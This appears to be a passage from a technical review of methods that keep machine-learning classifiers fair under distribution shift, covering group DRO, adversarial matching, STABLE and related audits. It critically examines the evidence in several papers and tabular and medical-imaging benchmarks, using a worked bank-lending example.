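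| Method | Accuracy, client 1 | Parity gap, client 1 | Accuracy, clients 2–4 | Parity gap, clients 2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, no penalty | 82.5% | 0.208 | 90.3% | 0.206 |
| Shared model, parity penalty | 74.8% | 0.022 | 89.9% | 0.029 |
| Shared model, SA-DRO | 79.3% | 0.041 | 89.6% | 0.042 |
| Separate models, parity penalty | 79.0% | 0.032 | 88.2% | 0.014 |

The penalty lowered the first client's accuracy by 7.7 points, which made the shared model worse for that client than a fair model trained on its own records. SA-DRO recovered 4.5 of those points, with a slightly larger parity gap. A second parity penalty gave a similar result. Robustness and a fairness penalty therefore worked well together here, where the shift was of the kind that the robust set covers. That set does not cover asymmetric covariate shift, and neither does the one used in group DRO.

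### Keeping the approval rate near a chosen level

A change in group proportions alone does not alter the parity gap. It alters the overall approval rate, and Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, build a definition of fairness on this. If the model approves a share $r_0$ of group 0 and $r_1$ of group 1, and group 1 makes up a share $\pi$ of applicants, the overall rate is

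$$P(\pi)=r_0+\pi\,(r_1-r_0).$$

With $r_0=80\%$ and $r_1=40\%$, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as $\pi$ goes from 0 to 1. The size of the slope is the parity gap, so demographic parity means that the overall rate doesn't depend on the mix of groups. They derive an equivalent result for true-positive rates.

Their method, STABLE, also keeps the rate near a chosen level $t$. It limits the mean squared deviation from $t$ over a range of group proportions, which splits into two parts:

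$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[(P(\pi)-t)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}_\pi\big(P(\pi)\big)+\big(\mathbb E_\pi[P(\pi)]-t\big)^2.$$

Limiting the first part limits the parity gap, and limiting the second keeps the average rate close to $t$. Suppose $\pi$ is uniform between 10% and 90%, and the root-mean-square deviation is at most 2 points. Ignoring sampling error, their theorem then guarantees a parity gap of at most 8.7 points and an approval rate within 5.5 points of $t$ anywhere in that range. They argue that DRO gives no comparable guarantee, because its sets of distributions are not tied to a specific kind of shift.

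Training STABLE involves fitting 30 logistic regressions to re-weighted versions of the data, then choosing the best mixture of these and models that give everyone the same answer. The comparison method chooses a mixture of the same models using an SA-DRO-style objective. On Adult and COMPAS, the SA-DRO-style mixture's approval rate was nearly constant across group proportions but far from $t$. On COMPAS under demographic parity, its fairest version gave everyone the same prediction, which depended on the random seed.

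Taturyan and colleagues also trained on incomes in California and tested on 11 other US states, whose racial compositions differ. STABLE's rate stayed closest to $t$ in every setting. It still varied a little between states, which they attribute to differences other than racial composition. The comparison favours STABLE because only its objective includes $t$. Users also may not want a constant rate, because a state with more high earners should receive more predictions of high income. Results on accuracy and fairness alone were mixed. STABLE did better than two established fairness methods on COMPAS, but on Adult it lost more accuracy than its rivals when all were held to a small parity gap.

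### Adversarial matching with group DRO

The closest reported success for the simple combination comes from medicine. Sha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FAST-CAD*, add adversarial matching to group DRO in a system that diagnoses stroke from video and audio of a person's face, tongue, arm movements and speech. There are 12 subgroups, one for each combination of three age bands, two genders and two postures (sitting and lying down). The objective is

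$$\min_F\;\Big[\max_{g}\;\mathbb E_{P_g}[\ell_F]+\lambda\sum_k L_{\text{adv}}^{k}\Big],$$

where $g$ ranges over the 12 subgroups and $L_{\text{adv}}^{k}$ is the adversarial matching term for attribute $k$ (age, gender or posture).

The results warrant unusual caution because Sha and colleagues posted the work as a preprint in November 2025 and withdrew it on 5 December, pending clarification of its authorship and ethics approval. The figures below come from a revised version. Standard deviations are in brackets, and the gap is the difference in AUC between the best and worst subgroups.

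| Version | AUC, % | Subgroup gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| Matching and group DRO | 92.5 (1.3) | 3.1 |
| Without matching | 90.3 (1.9) | 5.6 |
| Without group DRO | 91.5 (1.6) | 5.9 |

Taken at face value, matching and group DRO together nearly halve the gap that remains with either one alone, without reducing accuracy. However, the error ranges for AUC overlap. With five runs per version, removing matching lowers the AUC by about two standard errors, and removing group DRO lowers it by about one. In a separate ablation that removes the adversarial network, the AUC is 89.3%, a point below that of the version without matching, although the two descriptions seem to refer to the same change.

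The gaps have no error ranges, but the subgroup sizes give an idea of the noise. The revised dataset has 2,430 subjects, or about 200 per subgroup, half of them with stroke. Even if cross-validation tests each subject once, an AUC of 92.5% measured on 200 people has a standard error of about 2 points. The highest and lowest of twelve such measurements would differ by about 6 points through chance alone. The gaps of 5.6 and 5.9 are therefore about what one would expect from a model that works equally well for every subgroup, and the gap of 3.1 is smaller.

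It is also unclear whether the data come from real or simulated people. On the project page, Sha and colleagues describe 243 subjects recorded under clinicians' supervision and report an AUC of 91.2% and a gap of 3.0. The revised paper also gives 243 subjects in its main text, but its conclusion and appendix describe 2,430 digital humans generated with a video game engine. Between the two versions, the AUCs of all nine methods in the main comparison rose by 0.8 to 1.3 points, and all nine standard deviations fell by 0.2 or 0.3. Replacing recorded people with ten times as many simulated ones would normally affect some methods much more than others.

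Even if the results hold, Sha and colleagues' setting is easier than the bank's. They have diagnoses for all 12 subgroups, so group DRO can measure the loss of each one. They also match the subgroups in the labelled training data and train the head to predict the correct labels for those same records. The simple combination applies the matching to new applicants, whose outcomes nobody knows.

The stroke dataset also avoids the main drawback of marginal matching. Half the subjects in every subgroup have had a stroke, so demographic parity and equalised odds do not conflict, and the error-sum bound is zero. Among real patients, stroke is more common in older people, and matching the age groups would remove information that a doctor would want.

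To explain why the two components should help each other, Sha and colleagues give a bound,

$$\max_g R_g\;\le\;R_{\text{avg}}+\beta\sqrt{I(Z;A)}+\gamma,$$

where $R_g$ is the loss in subgroup $g$, $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the average loss, and $I(Z;A)$ measures how much the representation reveals about the group. Matching reduces $I(Z;A)$, while group DRO reduces the left-hand side directly. But the constant $\gamma$ stands for "irreducible group differences" and can be large. Under the reversed mapping in the worked example, the representation of new applicants reveals nothing about their group, the average error is 50% and group 1's error is 100%. The bound then holds only if $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, so it does not rule out that failure.

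They report that the accuracy of probes for gender and posture fell to 50.0% after matching. About 60% of the subjects are male, so a probe that always guessed "male" would do better. The figure must either be a balanced accuracy or come from a probe that failed to learn even the class proportions.

One test did involve a shift, using an outside group of 860 subjects filmed with consumer cameras in home settings. The AUC fell 7.4 points, from 92.5% to 85.1%, while two rival systems lost 12.7 and 14.3 points. The worst subgroup's AUC was 81.9%, which is 3.2 points below the average, compared with 1.7 points on the original data. The ablations were not run on these subjects, so the test does not show whether the smaller drop came from matching, group DRO or the system's pretrained encoders.

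### Worst cases of the fairness measure

The simple combination makes the prediction loss robust and measures fairness on one particular sample of new applicants. In *Dr. FERMI* (2023), Baharlouei and Razaviyayn did the reverse. They kept a prediction loss on the source data and penalised the worst fairness violation over a set of nearby distributions:

$$\min_F\;\mathbb E_S[\ell_F]+\lambda\max_{Q\in\mathcal U(P_S)}D_Q(\hat Y,A).$$

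Their measure $D$ is the exponential Rényi mutual information. As Lei and colleagues define it, this is the chi-squared divergence between the joint distribution of decisions and groups and the distribution that would result if the two were independent. For two groups with shares $p_0$ and $p_1$, approval rates $r_0$ and $r_1$, and an overall approval rate $r$, it works out as

$$D=\frac{p_0\,p_1\,(r_0-r_1)^2}{r\,(1-r)}.$$

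The measure is zero exactly when demographic parity holds, but it also depends on the sizes of the groups. With two equal groups and approval rates of 60% and 40%, it is 0.04. If group 1 makes up 5% of applicants, the same rates give 0.008, so the penalty is a fifth as strong.

With groups of equal size and these approval rates, approved members of group 0 are 30% of all applicants and refused members are 20%, and the figures are reversed for group 1. Suppose the adversary can move each of these four shares by up to 2 percentage points but must keep the groups equal in size. In the worst case, it raises the approval rate in group 0 to 64% and lowers it in group 1 to 36%, so the gap grows from 20 to 28 points and $D$ rises to 0.078.

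The adversary in this example adds 8 points to the gap of any model, regardless of which applicants change, so this kind of robustness amounts to a stricter penalty on the source gap. It may help by leaving a margin for error, but it uses no information about well-paid members of group 1. The method is useful when there are no target data, but the bank has some, and the method doesn't use them.

Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn (2024) generalised the approach to other f-divergences in *f-FERM* and addressed training in small batches. A fairness penalty computed on a batch is biased. Suppose both groups have an approval rate of 50% and a batch has 16 members of each. The true gap is zero, but the squared gap in a batch averages $2\times0.25/16=0.031$, the same as a true gap of 18 points would give without noise. *f-FERM* rewrites the divergence as an average over records, maximised over auxiliary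 variables, so that every batch gives an unbiased gradient. Its robust version also uses a ball around the source distribution.

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023) started from the triangle inequality in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*. With $r_a^S$ and $r_a^T$ for group $a$'s approval rates in the source and the target,

$$|r_0^T-r_1^T|\;\le\;|r_0^S-r_1^S|+|r_0^T-r_0^S|+|r_1^T-r_1^S|.$$

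The target gap is small if the source gap is small and neither group's rate changes much. Without target data, the changes in the two groups' rates are unknown. Jiang and colleagues bounded them by perturbing the model instead of the data, since a change in the inputs can have the same effect on a prediction as a change in the model's weights. For example, if a model multiplies an income of 2 by a weight of 1, raising the income to 3 or the weight to 1.5 gives the same prediction of 3. Their robust fairness regularisation therefore penalises the largest change in each group's predictions that a small change in the weights can cause.

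The equivalence is exact for one person, but a single change in the weights has to represent a shift in everyone's inputs. The size of the perturbation also limits the size of the shift it can represent. If the old members of group 1 had incomes near 1 and the new ones have incomes near 3, the income weight would have to triple, which is a large perturbation.

For demographic parity, the bank does not need this bound, because it can compute both target approval rates from the unlabelled applications. The method is more useful before any new applications arrive.

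Wang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Your Fairness?*, looked at how sharply each group's loss rises when conditions change. Two groups can have the same loss on the source data even though the loss function curves much more steeply around the minimum for one of them. If the loss near the minimum grows as $\tfrac12 c\,\epsilon^2$ for a disturbance of size $\epsilon$, then at $\epsilon=0.2$ the loss rises by 0.02 for a group with curvature $c=1$ and by 0.18 for a group with $c=9$. Their curvature matching method adds a penalty on the difference between the groups' distributions of curvature, so that a disturbance raises both groups' losses by similar amounts. This method, too, uses only source data. It equalises the response to a disturbance that affects both groups, whereas under asymmetric covariate shift only one group changes.

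### A worst case tied to the target

In Rezaei and colleagues' game, the adversary chooses the probability $Q(y\mid x)$ of each label for every target input. These probabilities must match certain averages from the source data, such as the average income of repayers, and give each target group a fixed share of positive labels.

Fixing those shares keeps the fairness penalty linear in the model's predictions. A true-positive rate is a fraction whose denominator is the number of people who would repay. If the adversary could change that number, the penalty would be a ratio of two unknowns. With the group rates fixed, the denominator is constant.

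But nobody has observed those rates. The bank could estimate them by re-weighting its source records with the density ratio of target to source. In the worked example, group 1's new repayment rate would depend on two records. If outcomes are noisy, and one borrower has an 80% chance of repaying and the other 20%, the estimate is 0% or 100% about a third of the time, although the true rate is 50%.

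The effect of matching the source averages is easiest to see without the fairness penalty. When the loss is the cross-entropy, the solution of the game is the most uncertain set of labels that satisfies the constraints. Write $s(x,y)$ for a weighted sum of the source statistics and, as before, $r(x)$ for the density ratio of source to target. The target density multiplies the uncertainty at each input and the source density multiplies the constraints, so setting the derivative to zero gives

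$$Q(y\mid x)\;\propto\;e^{\,r(x)\,s(x,y)}.$$

The log-odds of repayment are therefore the difference in scores multiplied by $r$. In the worked example, $r$ is 1.8 for members of group 0 and 0.004 for well-paid members of group 1. If the difference in scores is 5 for every likely repayer, the model gives likely repayers in group 0 a 99.99% chance of repaying and well-paid likely repayers in group 1 a 50.5% chance.

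This is nearly the opposite of the weighted-entropy method. Both use the same ratio of source to target, but Rezaei and colleagues make the model uncertain where source records are scarce, while Havaldar and colleagues push it to be confident there. Unlike the reversed mapping, the uncertain model cannot be confidently wrong about the new applicants, but its predicted 50.5% chance of repayment gives the bank almost no basis for a decision.

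The predictions are also highly sensitive to errors in the density ratio. If a smooth estimator returned $r=0.4$ instead of 0.004 for the well-paid members of group 1, the predicted chance of repayment would rise from 50.5% to 88% without any new evidence about who repays. An error in the other direction would move predictions closer to 50% for people who are well represented in the source data.

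Havaldar and colleagues blamed density estimation for this method's poor results in their tests. Density estimation is hard even with a modest number of features. Cutting each of the 11 features in Drug into two ranges gives 2,048 combinations, far more than 50 target records can cover. Any estimator has to rely on assumptions for most of them, such as that nearby inputs are equally common. A bank with thousands of unlabelled applications could estimate the ratio better, but it would still have only two old records showing whether well-paid members of group 1 repay.

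## Benchmarks and audits on shifts found in real data

Havaldar and colleagues created their shifts with a formula that left every person's label probabilities unchanged. Real shifts between states, years or hospitals can take any form, including changes in how often people with the same features repay a loan or have a disease. Researchers have tested group DRO, fairness constraints and representation matching on many such shifts, but hardly ever in combination.

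### Tree models trained on average loss

The choice of models to compare matters even before the population changes. For tabular data, practitioners usually use a large set of decision trees rather than a neural network. Gradient boosting builds such a set by adding small trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost and LightGBM are two widely used implementations.

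Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, compared 17 types of model on eight datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and Communities and Crime, in more than 340,000 configurations:

- Seven robust methods, all on neural networks. They included group DRO, as well as chi-squared DRO and DRO on the highest-loss records, each with and without a filter for outliers.
- Three fairness methods, all on boosted trees. One changes the data before training, one constrains the training and one adjusts the decisions afterwards.
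- Four tree ensembles trained on average loss.
- Logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, also trained on average loss.

Each dataset was divided into four groups by two attributes, such as race and sex. On all eight datasets, tree models trained to minimise average loss matched or beat the robust and fairness methods on overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap between groups. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly more accurate than group DRO and chi-squared DRO, both overall and in the worst group, even though group DRO minimises worst-group loss, which is closely related to worst-group accuracy.

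RGD with matching might beat a plain network and still do worse than a tree model that the bank could train in seconds, and a comparison made only among neural networks would not show this. Havaldar and colleagues included no tree models, so their results don't show whether the weighted-entropy method would have beaten one. The simple combination can't switch to trees, however, because a tree ensemble has no encoder for the matching penalty to adjust.

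The trees' success doesn't prove that robust losses are useless. Gardner and colleagues note that they could not separate the effect of the model from that of the objective, because they did not train trees with a robust loss. They also tested on held-out records from the same datasets rather than on data from new places.

Selecting the final model with the lowest loss on the worst-off records sometimes sharply reduced worst-group accuracy for the robust networks, but trees selected this way stayed near their best. Tuning the trees also took little compute: 12,000 XGBoost runs on the largest dataset took one day on one processor, while 3,250 runs of chi-squared DRO took 58 days on a GPU.

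### Fifteen tasks with new populations

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) tested 19 methods on populations missing from the training data. They kept only tasks on which a well-tuned tree model lost significant accuracy, so the selection did not favour trees. The table shows six of the 15 tasks.

| Prediction | What differs in the target | Accuracy lost by the best boosted trees, points |
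|---|---|---|
| Student's next answer | School | 34.5 |
| Repayment of a home-equity loan | Outside estimate of risk | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| Food stamps | Region | 2.4 |
| Income | Region | 1.3 |

No method consistently beat the boosted trees on the target. The robust methods reduced the gap between source and target accuracy by lowering source accuracy. A model that scores 80% on both populations has no gap, but it is less accurate on both than a model that scores 90% on the source and 82% on the target.

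The methods included group DRO and several kinds of representation matching, but the groups were usually regions, schools or insurance types rather than demographic groups. These methods need at least two such groups in the training data, so they could not run on five of the tasks, including home-equity lending, the task most like the bank's. No method received unlabelled target records, which the simple combination relies on. Gardner and colleagues also chose each method's settings by source accuracy, which may have selected the least robust version of each robust method.

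Labels and inputs both shifted. The loss of accuracy correlated with the change in label rates (0.71), and home-equity lending was among the four tasks where label rates changed most. Methods designed to handle changes in label rates often lowered accuracy on both populations. The study measured only accuracy, so a fairness advantage could have gone unnoticed.

### What changes between states and years

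Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tried to find out how much lost accuracy comes from changed inputs and how much from changed label probabilities. They compared the source and the target on a shared distribution of inputs,

$$s(x)\;\propto\;\frac{p_S(x)\,p_T(x)}{p_S(x)+p_T(x)},$$

which is high only where both populations have many people.

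Suppose 80% of source applicants and 20% of target applicants have low incomes, so the shared distribution is half low-income and half high-income. The model misclassifies 10% of low-income and 20% of high-income applicants in the source, and 15% and 30% in the target. Its total error therefore rises from 12% in the source to 27% in the target. On the shared distribution, its error is 15% with the source's outcomes and 22.5% with the target's. Changed label probabilities therefore account for 7.5 points of the 15-point increase, and the changed mix of incomes accounts for the rest.

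The researchers applied this to census and traffic data using XGBoost. The last column of the table shows how well source accuracy predicts target accuracy across 22 methods with 200 settings each.

| Data | Source and target | Accuracy lost, points | Share from changed label probabilities | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
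| Taxi trips | New York, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance | 2010, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income (constructed) | Mostly younger, mostly older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Changed inputs caused most of the performance loss only in the comparison between years and in the shift the researchers built themselves. Across 169 pairs of populations, changed label probabilities caused more than half of the loss in 87% of cases (the paper's introduction gives 80%). Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features explain this. For example, a census record does not describe the local economy, so people with the same record can have different incomes in Puerto Rico and elsewhere.

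Covariate shift rules out such changes, so the assumption behind importance weighting and the weighted-entropy bound fails for most of these pairs. However, people who appear only in the target, such as the bank's well-paid members of group 1, have almost no weight in the shared distribution, so the decomposition attributes their errors to changed inputs whatever the real cause.

These results can be consistent with TableShift, where changes in label rates correlated with the loss of accuracy. A change in label rates usually also changes label probabilities, as in the recession example, and the decomposition would then attribute the loss to label probabilities.

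DRO's results varied greatly with the settings, even though a KL or chi-squared ball allows label probabilities to change, which might have given DRO an advantage here. The ranking of methods also changed from one pair to the next. Fairness methods were about as accurate as the XGBoost models they were built on. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; revised August 2025), a larger version of the study, compared 45 methods on 172 pairs and found robust methods no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and how its settings were chosen affected performance more than the shape or radius of the robust set. Neither version uses fairness on the target as its main measure.

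Liu and colleagues also trained a model on the largest demographic group in each of five standard fairness datasets and tested it on the smallest (in Adult, white men and non-white women, respectively). The model's error was only slightly higher than that of the best model for the smaller group. This minor result bears on the theory of matching, in which Havaldar and colleagues assume that the two groups' best rules often disagree. On these datasets, one group's rule seems to serve another fairly well. This finding applies to the original inputs, and an encoder that merges different kinds of people could still create disagreement.

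### Fairness from California to other states

Two studies from 2026 measured the fairness of models trained in one state and tested in others. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) describes models that predict public insurance coverage, trained on 20,000 Californians and tested on 5,000 people from each of eight states, including California. Three established fairness methods had nearly the same inequality in true-positive rates between men and women as a plain support vector machine, both in California and elsewhere. They therefore had no real fairness advantage in California that could be lost in other states.

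The paper's own method had the most equal true-positive rates in every state over 100 runs. It minimises a coherent risk measure, which is a worst-case average over a set of distributions, so it is related to DRO. This result is more favourable to robustness than the results of the accuracy benchmarks. Coverage rates differed between states, so labels shifted along with inputs. However, men and women had similar coverage rates, which removes much of the conflict between fairness measures.

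In the version of Taturyan and colleagues' 11-state test that compares people with the same true label, two ordinary fairness methods kept less of their effect than STABLE did. Both methods' rates stayed above the chosen level in every state and varied more with the states' racial mix. STABLE was at least comparable in accuracy. White residents made up 68% to 95% of the population in the test states, so the test gives little evidence about states where they are a minority. The researchers also used labelled data from three other states to choose settings, which a bank with one labelled population could not do.

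### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Medical models often lose accuracy on data from new institutions. *Clinical AI in Radiology* (2026) cites a review of 83 studies in which almost half of the externally tested models had at least a moderate drop in accuracy, and nearly a quarter had a major one.

The study closest to the simple combination is Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), the journal version of *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five outside datasets from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Their six training methods included average loss, group DRO, adversarial matching and class-conditional adversarial matching. For each disease, they measured the gap between groups in the share of patients with that disease whom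 the model missed. For the label "no finding", they used the gap in the share of sick patients whom the model declared healthy.

On the Boston data, networks trained to detect an enlarged heart by minimizing average loss had a 20-point gap between patients over 80 and those under 40. Group DRO and adversarial matching could each close this gap with similar AUROC.

Models that were fair in Boston were not reliably fair at other hospitals. The researchers measured the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere for 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute. It was negative for five combinations and positive but below 0.5 for three more. It was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung and sex and race combined. Models on the Pareto front in Boston were often not on it at other hospitals.

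The researchers then took the fairest Boston model from each method, provided its AUROC was adequate, and measured how far its fairness gap on outside data exceeded the smallest gap any model achieved there. Adversarial matching had the smallest average excess across 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and attribute. It kept an advantage over training on average loss and also did better than group DRO.

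The reported p-value for comparing matching with average loss, about $10^{-117}$, greatly overstates the evidence. A rank-sum test on 42 results per method cannot give a p-value below $10^{-25}$, so the test must have used the 1,000 bootstrap resamples. Taking more resamples would make the p-value smaller without adding any new patients. The 42 results also share models and images, so they are not independent.

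Inputs and labels both shifted. A collapsed lung appears in 3.4% of the Boston images, 0.3% of the Spanish ones and 28.4% of the images in one Maryland dataset. The shift could also affect groups differently. When a model trained in California was applied in Boston, the share of sick patients it declared healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points. The gap in California had been almost zero, so removing unfairness there could not have prevented the one in Boston.

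Models whose representations revealed the least about the patient's group were fairer outside Boston, on average, than models chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. This finding could help the bank directly, because checking what a representation reveals requires no outcomes. However, Yang and colleagues used linear probes, which can miss group information, as Parikh and colleagues found.

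Each network in the study used either group DRO or matching, but not both, and the matching used labelled Boston images instead of unlabelled images from the new hospital. Sha and colleagues combined the two methods for stroke diagnosis but ran no ablations on their outside cohort.

Simpler corrections can also stop working. In *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025), which studies networks that outline the heart in MRI scans, oversampling the under-represented group narrowed the performance gap on the original data but not on an outside dataset. The plain model had no significant gap on the outside dataset, so oversampling had little to correct there.

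### Auditing the worst case near the data

An audit can estimate how unfair a finished model could become if the population changed slightly. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) computes the largest fairness gap over a Wasserstein ball around the observed records. Within this ball, a person's features can change, but their group and label stay fixed.

For demographic parity, the calculation goes as follows:

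1. For each person, find the distance $d_i$ to the model's decision boundary, which is the smallest change in features that would reverse the decision.
2. List the reversals that would widen the gap in one direction, such as approving refused members of group 0 and refusing approved members of group 1. A reversal in a group of $n$ people adds $1/n$ to the gap.
3. Make the reversals with the largest effect per unit of cost first, until the budget runs out. With squared distances and radius $\delta$, each reversal costs $d_i^2$ and the budget is $N\delta^2$ for $N$ people.
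4. Repeat for the opposite direction and keep the larger result.

The bank approves 60 of 100 new applicants in each of two groups, so the parity gap is zero. At a radius of 0.1, the squared distances that applicants are moved can total at most $200\times0.01=2$. Suppose 10 refused members of group 0 and 20 approved members of group 1 are 0.2 from the decision boundary, and everyone else is at a distance of 1. Reversing the 30 nearby decisions uses 1.2 of this total. The remaining 0.8 is enough for four-fifths of another reversal, since the method can split a record. The worst-case gap in favor of group 0 is therefore 0.308. A model can have a parity gap of zero and still be fragile if many people are close to the boundary. Small groups are the most fragile because each reversal changes their approval rate more.

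The researchers first drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 records from each of eight datasets and found that fairness gaps varied widely between samples, even when the model stayed the same. Some of this variation is unavoidable. With 500 people in each group and approval rates near 50%, the difference in rates has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

They then trained 10,000 support vector machines on samples of 1,000 home-equity loan records, with age as the protected attribute and a radius of 0.01. As the theory predicts, the worst-case gap usually exceeded the "true" gap. The true gap was measured on the full dataset from which the samples came, so the experiment tested protection against an unrepresentative sample but not against a shift to a new place or year.

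The theorem is similarly limited to the population the sample came from. With enough records and a large enough radius, the worst case computed from the sample is, with high probability, at least the true gap in that population. A second result limits how pessimistic the estimate can be. To cover a shifted population too, the radius must be at least the distance to that population. With standardised features, if group 1 makes up half the records and all its members' incomes rise by two standard deviations, the mean squared movement is 2. The distance is the square root of that, about 1.4, which is about 140 times the radius in the experiment.

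The ball also fixes the share of each combination of group and label, so it excludes the changes in label rates that TableShift and the X-ray data contain. This omission is serious for demographic parity but matters less for equalised odds, which a change in label rates alone does not affect. The bank could audit equalised odds only on its old records, but it could audit demographic parity on the new applicants, which would indicate how stable the current gap might be under a further small change in who applies.
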